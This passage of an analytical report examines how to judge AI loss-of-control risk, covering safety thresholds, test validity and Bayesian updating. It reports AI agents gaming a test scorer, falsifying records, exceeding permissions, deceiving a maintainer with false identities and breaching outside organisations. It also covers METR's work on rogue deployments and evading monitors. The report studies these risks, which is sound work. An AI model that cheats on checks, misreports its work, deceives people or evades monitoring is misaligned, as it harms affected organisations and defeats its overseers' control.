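Developers can also change a threshold as models approach it. According to Fortune, OpenAI had said it would not release a model above "medium risk", but its 2025 revision left room to release one with "critical risk" if a rival had already released something similar. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The 2026 policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if only careful developers paused, those with the weakest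 protections would set the pace.

That concern is reasonable, but it also shows that a company's voluntary threshold is a weaker commitment than it seems. Some revisions make the rules stricter, as when Google added its tracked levels. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, welcomes that addition but criticises Google for still relying on internal judgement. Developers could make revisions easier to assess by publishing how their current models would fare under both the old and new rules.

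Anthropic now asks for a strong argument at each threshold instead of listing the required tests and safeguards in advance. This lets the company use new evidence, but it admits that developers may disagree about what makes an argument good. A sensible compromise is to set an early threshold that triggers an outside review, and let the reviewers judge the danger. That threshold can be somewhat arbitrary without much harm, as long as it is low enough.

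### How large a safety margin should be

How low the line must be depends on how much a model's ability could grow before the developer is ready. Google sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels, intended to warn that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. It may lower them or test more often if progress speeds up. If ability grows steadily, a developer can estimate the margin as:

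margin = *g* × (*t* + *s*) + *e*

Here *g* is growth per month, *t* is the number of months between assessments, *s* is the number of months needed to install safeguards, and *e* allows for measurement error. Suppose a developer sets a critical level of 170 on an index that rises by 14 points a year. The developer assesses models every four months and needs three months to prepare safeguards. The index would rise by about 8 points over those seven months. Allowing another 5 points for error, the developer would set the alert at about 157.

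When a measure grows by doubling, the margin between the alert level and the critical level is a ratio. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows almost fourfold in seven months, so a critical level of 40 hours requires an alert at about 10 hours. If a better scaffold could double the measured horizon, the alert should be at about 5 hours. A developer unsure of the growth rate should use the high end of its estimate, because reviewing a model too early usually does less harm than reviewing it too late.

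The relevant gap is the one between assessments, and it may differ from the gap between public releases. Anthropic deployed Opus 4.6 internally before releasing it, and attributes much of the sabotage risk to internal use. An assessment that is ready only by the public release comes too late for the earlier period of internal use.

Average growth is a poor guide to the next model's score when scores can jump. In Palisade's replication test, the success rate rose 10 points from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, reaching 16%, and then jumped to 81% with Opus 4.6. A developer with a critical level of 50% might have set its alert at 30%, leaving a margin of twice the earlier gain. Opus 4.5 would not have triggered the alert, and Opus 4.6 would have passed both levels at once. An alert based on partial progress could have given earlier warning, because Opus 4.5 was already much better than Opus 4 at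 transferring the weights.

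## Whether test scores predict behaviour outside the test

A safety margin protects people only if the test score it is based on accurately predicts what models do outside the test. Psychologists call this predictive validity. An employer can check it for a hiring test by comparing applicants' scores with the quality of their work a year later. Researchers have no later outcome to compare for loss of control, so they have to find a substitute.

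### Substitutes for an outcome nobody has seen

Williams and colleagues forecast how often new OpenAI models would misbehave and compared their forecasts with real use, but most of the misbehaviour was mild. Huang and colleagues studied much more serious misbehaviour, but only in simulations. Neither study can show that scores predict serious misbehaviour in real use.

A good test also looks less predictive when developers successfully act on its warnings. For example, a test might flag 10 of 100 models as dangerous. Without extra safeguards, 8 of those 10 would cause a serious incident, as would 5 of the other 90. If developers respond to the warnings and only one flagged model causes an incident, the incident rate is 10% among flagged models and about 6% among the rest. The test would look almost useless, although 80% of the models it flagged would have caused an incident without the extra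 safeguards.

### How Huang and colleagues built and checked their score

Huang and colleagues measured the three factors in their loss-of-control score with 29 tasks covering 13 narrower traits.

| Factor | Traits | Example of a task |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned motive | Curiosity beyond the assigned task, self-preservation, power-seeking, favouring AI over people, sycophancy | Does the model abandon a choice it normally makes if that choice threatens its survival? |
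| Harm-enabling capability | Autonomy, cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Can the model carry out separate steps of copying itself? |
| Monitoring evasion | Situational awareness, sandbagging, deception, persuasion, sabotage | Can the model find the monitoring program among the files on its machine? |

Each task gives a score from 0 to 1. Huang and colleagues averaged the task scores for each trait, averaged the trait scores within each of the three factors, and multiplied the three averages. The 13 models they tested had final scores between 0.06 and 0.17.

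To check the score, they wrote 20 scenarios in which an agent could do something harmful, such as shutting down a competing agent to free up memory. Each scenario had 20 versions with different surface details, for 400 cases in total. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 acted as the monitor and, separately, as a judge with the agent's full record and access to the same environment. A case counted as a failure only if the agent took the harmful action and the monitor missed it.

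Across the 13 models, the overall score correlated at 0.84 with the average failure rate. The team also calculated a score for each scenario from the three traits most relevant to it. Across all pairs of models and scenarios, these scores correlated at 0.57 with the failure rates.

A straight line accounts for about 71% of the variation in the first case and 32% in the second (the squares of the correlations). Some of this difference is noise, since a failure rate of 30% measured on 20 cases has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Averaging over 20 scenarios removes much of that noise, along with real differences between scenarios. The score is therefore better at ranking models by overall risk than at predicting where a particular model will fail.

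### What the correlation does not establish

Thirteen models are a small sample, so the 95% interval around 0.84 runs from about 0.54 to 0.95. That interval assumes the models are independent, but five of them come from Alibaba's Qwen family.

A larger problem is that the outcome closely resembles the tests used to predict it. For instance, the sabotage tasks in the evasion factor measure how often an agent escapes a monitor after completing a risky job, and the scenarios measure much the same thing over more steps. Huang and colleagues also designed each scenario around three of the traits they had already tested. A high correlation therefore shows that short tests can stand in for longer simulations at lower cost, but not how well either predicts behaviour in a real company.

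Some scenarios also steer the model towards the harmful action. In one, the agent's standing instructions told it to keep a secret copy of malicious software that it was supposed to delete. Compliance shows that a model will follow harmful instructions, which matters for misuse, but it gives little evidence of what the model would do unprompted. Part of the correlation may therefore arise because some models are more obedient than others in both kinds of test.

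GPT-4.1 is also a weak monitor for models released in late 2025 and 2026. Huang and colleagues chose it to study a weaker model overseeing stronger ones, but a better monitor might change the ranking as well as lower every failure rate. On Anthropic's and the UK AI Security Institute's tests, the ranking of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Mythos Preview depended on what the monitor could see. GPT-4.1 was the judge as well. If it overlooked a subtle harmful action, the case counted as safe, so the most skilful models could look safer than they are.

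The study also compared models at one time instead of following successive generations, and developers' safety training differs. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but Gemini 3 Pro failed more often. If differences like this produced much of the correlation, the score might be worse at predicting how one developer's next model will differ from its last. No model scored above 0.17, so the study doesn't show what a score of 0.4 would mean.

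An experiment on one model, Qwen3.5-27B, gives stronger evidence than a correlation that the score's components matter, because it changed factors and measured the effect on the failure rate. Training the model to reduce its three most pronounced problem motives lowered the rate from 32% to 25%. Telling the monitor which kinds of evasion the model was best at lowered it only from 32% to 30%, and doing both lowered it to 22%. However, the failures were still measured in the same set of simulations.

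To test properly whether the scores predict behaviour in use, researchers could commit to the formula now, score each new model at release, and publish the predicted ranking before anyone knows how the models behave. They should also compare the ranking's accuracy with that of a forecast based only on the models' general ability.

### The incidents of summer 2026

Test scores can be compared with three sets of incidents in 2026 that had effects outside a simulation. All began during cybersecurity tests, but the agents' actions reached real people or organisations.

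The largest began in July, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and about 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Their main aim was to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

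According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the agents gained administrator-level access to part of the company's systems and downloaded private code and data. Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95% of the agents to an internal research model and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be highly persistent and did not intend to release it.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency, which reported the disclosure in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), also said that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems.

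The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour in its own work. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted a cybersecurity challenge with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created false identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

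### What earlier scores had indicated

The table compares the abilities involved in the OpenAI and AISI incidents with the results of earlier tests.

| Ability or tendency | Its part in the incidents | What earlier tests had indicated |
|---|---|---|
| Long technical work and hacking | The agents worked for days, and OpenAI's found previously unknown flaws. | Scores had risen steeply, so such break-ins were foreseeable. |
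| Covert action | OpenAI's agents tried to deceive a scorer. The agent in AISI's worst case deceived people. | Mythos 5 had a near-zero stealth success rate when a monitor could read its reasoning, but a much higher one when it could not. |
| Control over visible reasoning | OpenAI's agents wrote openly about cheating. | GPT-5.6 Sol had shown little control over long chains of thought. |
| Situational awareness | OpenAI's agents knew they were being scored but misunderstood how. | Models were good at recognising tests, but this does not show that they understood the scoring. |
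| Cheating | It was the main purpose of the Hugging Face attack. | METR had found more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same kind of harness. |
| Coordination | OpenAI's agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. | None of the five abilities tracked here covers it. |

The capability scores were a fair guide to what the agents could do, and METR's cheating count was the best guide to what they would do without being asked. METR collected that count to correct its estimate of Sol's time horizon. However, this match between test results and behaviour was found in hindsight, and only a small share of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on Sol. The rest ran on the internal model, which is not in any of the public series, so no one could have got a direct warning about it from them.

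In the OpenAI and AISI incidents, agents broke the rules to complete or pass an assigned task. None of the five motives that Huang and colleagues measured directly covers this. The closest is curiosity beyond the assigned task, on which models generally scored low. Because the combined score multiplies its factors, leaving out a common motive could give a reassuring score to a model that would cheat whenever a task became difficult. None of the 13 models they tested was involved in the summer's known incidents, so researchers cannot yet check the score against those incidents.

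### Do tests understate what agents do in open settings?

The incidents may show that ordinary tests miss behaviour that appears when many agents work for a long time with access to real systems. This would explain the scale of the Hugging Face attack. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Agents sometimes ruined their own chances of passing the test to gather information for the others. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the message exchange with a larger reasoning budget. A test of one agent with a small budget would have missed these behaviours.

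Hugging Face was a real company with working defences, so the attack also partly answers the objection that Palisade's replication test used unrealistically poorly defended targets. But the agents were trying to cheat on a test, not to replicate, so the attack doesn't show how often they would copy themselves onto such systems.

This reading omits the effect of the test conditions. OpenAI had removed safeguards to measure the models' full ability. In preliminary experiments, it found that its production software and standing instructions could cut the rate at which a model compromised outside infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. With a reduction that large, behaviour seen in 20% of test runs would appear in fewer than 0.2% of runs with the production set-up. The finding comes from OpenAI, and Wijk and colleagues did not check it, so it is weaker evidence than an independent replication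 would be.

### Or do the incidents show poor containment?

The other reading is that developers and testers gave capable agents an opening and then failed to watch them. Events at OpenAI fit this reading. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. In May, agents began leaving one another messages. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but they decided not to stop it. On 5 July, they discovered that agents had taken over a shared service and shut it down. Cybersecurity tests resumed two days later, and the attack on Hugging Face followed.

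The agents therefore did not need to be especially good at avoiding detection. In their reasoning, they openly described their attempts to cheat, and OpenAI says the automated review it uses in some products would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked. Wijk and colleagues found falsified records of tool use in about 7% of the transcripts, but the examples they saw were small experiments and easy to spot. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, so they may have missed subtler falsifications.

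Faulty tasks also pushed agents towards cheating. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved. OpenAI found that these unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. In AISI's test, some prompts mistakenly led agents to believe that they could solve the challenge only by going beyond its intended scope.

Poor containment explains how agents reached outside systems, but not why they chose to attack them. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the Hugging Face attack as out of scope and joined it anyway. AISI saw unsanctioned actions even in some runs where the agent had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge properly. CyberScoop's news article *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI concluded alignment had failed as much as security had.

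AISI's runs help separate the two explanations because several models faced the same kind of environment. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35 (3%). The other five took none in 44 runs between them. If the environment were the only cause, these rates should have been similar. But those five models had only about nine runs each, and a model with a true rate of 21% would have about a 12% chance of taking no unsanctioned actions in nine runs. The comparison would also be unfair if Mythos 5 had received more of the faulty prompts.

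Both readings can be true, because whether containment is adequate depends on what the agents can do. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. The incidents are good evidence that the precautions were no longer enough for the agents' technical skill and willingness to break rules. They are much weaker evidence that the agents were skilled at evading control, since nobody was reading their reasoning as they worked, and a monitor that did so might have stopped them.

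### Why incident counts are not a rate

The number of incidents on record depends on the models' behaviour, how much people used them, and how closely anyone was watching:

recorded incidents = *n* × *p* × *d*

The expected number of recorded incidents is *n* × *p* × *d*, where *n* is the number of runs, *p* is the chance of an incident in each run, and *d* is the share of incidents that somebody detects and reports. If a developer doubles its runs and raises detection from 10% to 50%, it can expect to record ten times as many incidents even if its models are no more likely to cause one. A developer that reviews none of its runs could report no incidents, however many occurred.

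The choice of denominator matters just as much. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face were 58% of those on the message board. If OpenAI had launched 30,000 agents in total, the attackers would have been about 2% of them. Among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined. The 2% figure is the most relevant to how often an agent in that test would end up in such an attack, while the 90% figure is the most relevant to what agents do once they have found others planning one.

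One agent's discovery drew in hundreds of others, so these 700 decisions were also not independent, and the attack could reasonably count as a single event. AISI's runs have the same problem on a smaller scale, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. AISI did review all 122 runs, which makes its figure of 10 the closest of the three to a rate. But the resulting 8% applies to one challenge with open internet access and no misuse filters, so it is weak evidence about ordinary use.

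The cluster of disclosures in July and August is also poor evidence of a sudden change in the models, because each disclosure gives other organisations a reason to search their records. AISI, for example, is now auditing its past tests for similar behaviour it may have missed. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to establish which models took part in an incident, under what conditions, and with which safeguards active. To show how often such incidents happen, developers would also have to publish how many agents they ran under those conditions and what share of the transcripts they reviewed, including for tests where nothing went wrong.

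## How far a trend should move an estimate of risk

Nobody can count past cases of loss of control, so an estimate of the risk has to start as a judgement and change as evidence arrives. Bayes' rule gives the size of each change. It uses odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 10% becomes odds of 1 to 9:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

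The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if risk is high, divided by its probability if risk is low. In the examples below, "high risk" means that models in the next few generations could escape their safeguards and cause severe harm.

### An expected rise and a surprising plateau

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that loss-of-control risk is high. It also thinks scores on a test of evading control are 95% likely to keep rising if the risk is high and 85% likely if it is low, because models are improving either way.

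| Observation | Probability if risk is high | Probability if risk is low | Likelihood ratio | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores keep rising | 95% | 85% | 1.12 | 11% |
| Scores level off | 5% | 15% | 0.33 | 3.6% |

A rise in the trend raises the estimate by about one point, while a plateau lowers it by more than six. The developer's own figures give a rise an 86% chance, so frequent small increases in the estimate balance occasional large decreases. Someone who confidently expects a trend should already have included it in their estimate, so they have little reason to become more worried when it continues.

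Small updates can add up. Ten rises in a row, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.12, would take the estimate from 10% to about 26%. But after the first few, the developer would expect the next rise whether risk was high or low, and the ratio would fall towards 1. A surprise can move the estimate more. If a sudden jump had a 20% chance under high risk and 5% under low risk, seeing one would raise the estimate from 10% to 31%.

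Reactions to METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace show why prior expectations matter. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems), thezvi reported making only minor updates because the result was no surprise. METR's own team and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had more reason to change their minds. According to the same post, the team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

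Forecasters should write down both probabilities before they see the result. Afterwards, it is easy to believe that one had expected it all along.

### When a plateau stops being reassuring

The plateau in the example lowered the estimate by almost two-thirds because it was unlikely if risk was high. Plateaus would be more common under high risk if dangerous models hid their abilities. Let *c* be the chance that a dangerous model hides a rise that would otherwise have appeared:

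P(plateau | high risk) = 0.05 + 0.95 × *c*

| Chance of concealment (*c*) | Probability of a plateau if risk is high | Estimate after a plateau |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 3.6% |
| 5% | 9.8% | 6.7% |
| 10% | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| 20% | 24% | 15% |

If the chance of concealment is 10%, a plateau provides almost no reassurance. At 20%, a plateau becomes a reason for more concern. Concealment also makes a rise less informative. At 10%, a rise is almost equally likely under both hypotheses, so neither a plateau nor a rise would move the estimate much.

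The table assumes that only dangerous models hide their progress. Weak elicitation can also cause a plateau, and it can hide progress in harmless models too. If weak elicitation hid 10% of rises under both hypotheses and no model concealed anything, a plateau would still lower the estimate to 6.4%. Concealment weakens the evidence more because dangerous models are more likely to do it.

Nobody has a good estimate of *c*. Audits have not found any model writing in its reasoning about underperforming on purpose, but OpenAI doubted that it could catch GPT-6 Astra doing so covertly. A developer that finds a plateau reassuring should therefore say how much concealment it assumed.

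### Counting the same evidence twice

If three rising series are independent and each has a likelihood ratio of 2, their combined ratio is 8, which raises a 10% estimate of risk to 47%. If one gain in general ability caused all three rises, the combined ratio is only 2, and the estimate goes to 18%.

To avoid double counting, a forecaster can take the series one at a time and ask what each adds to the ones before it:

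combined ratio = LR(first) × LR(second, given the first) × LR(third, given the first two)

If the first ratio is 2 but the second and third series contribute ratios of only 1.2 and 1.1, the combined ratio is about 2.6 and the estimate rises to 23%.

Reassuring evidence can overlap too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues for the safety of the company's models through eight main claims. The most important, according to the outside commentary *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Several of the other claims treat the absence of observed misbehaviour as evidence that there is little to find, which makes sense only if models can't hide it well. The first limitation Anthropic lists is that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

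Clean audits lower an estimate of risk less when they all depend on the same uncertain assumption. Suppose three audits always clear a harmless model and each have a one-in-three chance of clearing a dangerous one. If the audits are independent, three clean results lower the estimated probability that a model is dangerous from 10% to 0.4%. If there is a 20% chance that a dangerous model can fool all three, and the audits are otherwise independent, the same results lower it only to 2.5%. More audits of the same kind could not bring it below about 2.2%. To lower it further, the developer would need a different kind of evidence, such as a test of whether access controls still work when monitoring fails.

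### Means, motive and opportunity

A model must have the means to cause harm, a motive to try, and an opportunity to succeed. The chance of all three is:

P(means) × P(motive, given means) × P(opportunity, given both)

Suppose a developer estimates a 50% chance that a model has the means, a 2% chance that it has the motive and a 20% chance that it has the opportunity. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.2%. If a new test convinces the developer that the model certainly has the means, the risk doubles to 0.4%. As with the score that Huang and colleagues use, the same doubling would add much more risk if the other two factors were not so small.

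This calculation holds motive and opportunity fixed, but evidence about means can change both. If the new ability is covert action, the developer has less reason to trust the tests behind its 2% estimate for motive. Raising that estimate to 10% would bring the first total to 2%, ten times the original figure. A more capable model may also get more opportunities, because people give it more important work.

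Motive and capability can rise together. Huang and colleagues compared Qwen models with and without step-by-step reasoning and found that reasoning increased both their capabilities and their misaligned motives. A forecaster who updated only their estimate of capability would miss part of the change in risk.

### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) applies this framework to AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concerns "rogue deployments", which METR defines as sets of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also shared unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used them and how the company monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each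 company, agreed which confidential details it could disclose, then wrote the public report.

METR drew its evidence on agents' means from six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information about how the companies used agents. It found that agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, when progress was easy to check. On MirrorCode, a benchmark METR built with Epoch AI, agents recreated complex programs without seeing the source code. Agents were much worse at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an adversary would do.

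Two results show how wide that gap was. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a METR researcher collected 16 strategies that would work against Anthropic's monitoring and 16 that would not. The company's best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart. With only 32 strategies, a model that was right 60% of the time would get only about three more answers right than one that guessed. In the other test, Claude Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000, and was told to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in any of four runs.

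METR judged motive mostly from real incidents and from cheating in its own tests, and gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of misalignment. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived users or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. 80,000 Hours reports that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one programming task once METR had made the task hard enough. Companies report much lower rates because most tasks are easier. An agent running out of computing power might likewise start a rogue deployment to get more resources for its task.

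METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. An agent acting only to finish a task would gain little by keeping extra copies running afterwards, so the evidence on motive supports a risk of small, temporary deployments more than a risk of lasting ones.

The best evidence on opportunity came from David Rein, the METR researcher who collected the strategies. He spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misaligned model would, and could disable or fool the existing monitors with modest effort. But monitors that could also read his notes would have caught him almost immediately. METR took this as a sign that models at the time would find it very hard to evade monitors, because they had to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks. The evidence is weaker for later models, because Astra can solve much longer problems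 without written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol could.

Rein estimated that a misaligned Claude taking many harmful actions would be discovered within days, or at most weeks. Some companies protected access to model weights better than others. Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve access, while 80,000 Hours knew of no such rule at Meta.

METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. Agents could not hide a large deployment from an active investigation or keep one running against a determined effort to shut it down. The conclusion about robustness depends on a company noticing the problem and responding urgently enough. METR expected the plausible robustness of such deployments to increase substantially in the following months.

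Four months later, about 700 agents at OpenAI joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched the agents, so they were not fully a rogue deployment, but nobody had permitted them to work together or attack an outside company. The attack supports METR's judgement about what agents might attempt. It provides little evidence about robustness, because the agents were not trying to survive a shutdown.

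### Limits of the assessment and later reviews

The companies could not veto METR's public report, so it was more independent than most earlier reviews. They could still redact confidential information or withdraw without an announcement. METR disclosed redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor central to the assessment. The absence of a damaging finding is therefore weaker evidence than its presence would have been. METR also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, so readers can't tell which one had the weakest protections.

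METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. The reviews it published that October and November covered only Anthropic. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the report's methods but agreed that the risk was low.

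METR's November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more unpublished data, but it was about automated research. It agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 2026 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both can be true, because crossing a threshold doesn't show that a model is dangerous.

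Only a second cross-company assessment would show how the limit on robustness had changed. That assessment would be most useful if METR gave new models the same tests, including the 32 strategies, and reported the earlier models' scores.

### What would change forecasters' minds

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a study of what evidence would change estimates of AI risk. The study took place in April and May 2023 and had 22 participants, 11 sceptical about the risk and 11 concerned. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting competitions. The concerned participants were all experts in the field, recruited through the effective altruism community and Open Philanthropy, which funded the study.

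For eight weeks, a group sceptical of AI risk and a group concerned about it read background material, debated and forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This outcome is broader than loss of control of a particular model, and much further in the future. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments they had heard.

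Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates. One of the strongest that would be settled by 2030 was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as replicating autonomously and avoiding shutdown. A positive finding would change the estimates of the sceptics, who distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to real demonstrations. If evaluators had not found such abilities by 2030, the concerned group would be less worried.

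Even so, the expected shifts were small. The institute estimated that one of the top cruxes would close about 5% of the gap between the groups, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points separating the median pair. At least half of each group had a question that was at least 5–10% as informative as learning for certain whether AI caused a catastrophe. The researchers caution that these measures are new, so it is hard to say whether such values are unusual.

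The groups' different starting estimates explain part of the difficulty. If both groups agreed that a finding had a likelihood ratio of 10, the sceptics' estimate would rise from 0.12% to 1.2%, and the concerned group's from 20% to 71%. The gap between them would grow from about 20 percentage points to about 70, so shared evidence doesn't necessarily bring two groups' estimates closer together.

The groups also differed on which evidence would most change their estimates. The concerned participants' top cruxes were mostly about alignment, and the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and harmful power-seeking by AI. Progress in many general AI capabilities was not a strong crux for either group. One of the most informative questions was whether a participant's peers would change their minds, which creates another risk of double counting. Someone who updates on a METR report, and again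 because colleagues updated on it, has counted the report twice. Forecasting Research Institute researchers also acknowledge that the crux questions are related and say they did not measure how closely.

METR's 2026 assessment only partly answers the replication question. It found small rogue deployments plausible, but not that they could survive a serious effort to shut them down. Palisade's agents copied models onto other machines, but those machines were poorly defended. A sceptic could reasonably raise their estimate of the risk a little and wait for a demonstration under harder conditions.

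Later results have tested the forecasters' expectations about progress more than their views on risk. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a second-hand account, describes a September 2025 follow-up to the institute's larger 2022 forecasting tournament. Superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to benchmark results that then occurred, and experts had also underestimated near-term progress. This is a reason to trust both groups less on the speed of AI development, but it doesn't show which group is right about catastrophe, because a sceptic can accept much faster progress and still think humans will stay in control.

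### The case for a large update

Trends in AI ability should move an estimate of risk a long way if a lack of ability is the main thing preventing harm. METR's assessment suggests that this was true of robust rogue deployments, because agents could plausibly start a deployment but lacked the skill to protect it. 80,000 Hours argues that until 2026 developers could dismiss questions about motive and opportunity because agents were too unreliable to act on them. That argument now holds only if companies actively make such actions difficult. If agents became skilled enough to sustain a deployment, protection would depend on their motives and the companies' safeguards. A rise in covert ability would matter even more, because it would also weaken developers' evidence about those motives and safeguards.

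The recent rise also surprised some forecasters and researchers. The tournament's superforecasters had given low odds to results that then happened by the forecast date, and METR's team had not expected the acceleration it found at Anthropic. Many people therefore had likelihood ratios further from 1 than they might remember.

The best argument against raising the risk estimate much is that agents have improved fastest on tasks where they can make many attempts and get quick, reliable feedback. A rogue deployment would have to avoid mistakes without that feedback, since a failed attempt could expose it. Agents might score higher on well-specified software tasks without getting better at avoiding such mistakes.

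This reply limits what a general capability trend can show, but it also means that a trend in agents' strategic judgement would be highly informative. If successive models began to recognise effective strategies reliably, or plan well when failure would have serious consequences, METR's main reason for confidence would weaken. Companies are working hard to improve this judgement because it is useful in ordinary work.

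### The case for a small update

The opposing view attributes the recent incidents to training. The Korea Times opinion article *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (2026) argues that companies train models to satisfy narrow measures of success, which encourages cheating, overconfidence and flattery. Its author sees no compelling evidence that better trained and better monitored models would escape human control. On this view, a rise in capability is weak evidence of loss-of-control risk, and the remedy is to train models for specific purposes with carefully chosen measures.

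The sceptical forecasters already expected AI to become very powerful. Their median probability that it would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 was 90%, yet they put the risk of catastrophe near 0.1%. A rising capability score therefore could not change their estimate of that risk much, but evidence that models seek power in harmful ways would change it more.

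Both arguments are strong reasons not to treat every new capability score as an alarm. But poor training could itself give a model a motive to evade control. An agent that cheats because its training rewarded apparent success does more damage if it can also break into another company's systems. And better monitoring would keep models under control only if it kept up with their ability to act covertly, which the trends are meant to track. The trends therefore justify a small increase in the estimate of risk while developers fix their training and monitoring, and a larger one if models' abilities improve faster than those fixes.

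*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), objects to single probabilities on the grounds that the uncertainty about AI comes mainly from ignorance, not randomness. In its example, a six-sided die has a star on one side and may have stars on three others, so the chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. CSET calls these lower and upper bounds belief and plausibility, and suggests using them to describe AI risk.

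The same approach works with likelihood ratios. A forecaster who knows only that a result's ratio is between 0.5 and 4 can report that it moves an estimate of 10% to somewhere between 5% and 31%. Reporting that range is more honest than giving a single figure, and it shows that the result could either lower or raise the estimate. But someone still has to decide whether to release the model, and Bayes' rule shows which assumption they most need to check. For a plateau, that is the chance of concealment, and for a rise, it is whether the same rise would have happened if risk were low.

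### Observations and updates

The table applies this reasoning to results that evaluators have seen or might see.

| Observation | Direction of the update | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Scores rise about as fast as expected | Slightly up | Forecasters made the prediction before the results and had already included the trend in their estimate. |
| Scores rise much faster than expected | Up | Evaluators kept the test the same, and lack of this ability had been preventing harm. |
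| Scores level off | Down, no change or up | The update is downward only if the test has room to rise, elicitation is strong and concealment is unlikely. |
| Several series rise together | Up by little more than for one series | One gain in general ability explains most of the shared rise. |
| Covert ability rises | Up by more than the score alone suggests | The developer relies on monitors or behavioural tests that the model could now mislead. |
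| An agent keeps copies running on a defended network | Strongly up | The agent received no help with the hard steps, and defenders were trying to remove the copies. |
| Agents in ordinary use take harmful steps to gain lasting power | Strongly up | Nobody instructed them to, and a mistake about the task does not explain their actions. |
| Several audits find no misbehaviour | Down, but only to a limit | The limit depends on the chance that a dangerous model could fool all the audits. |
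| A repeat of METR's assessment again finds that companies could shut down rogue deployments | Down | METR tested newer models as thoroughly as before, and no company with worse results withdrew. |
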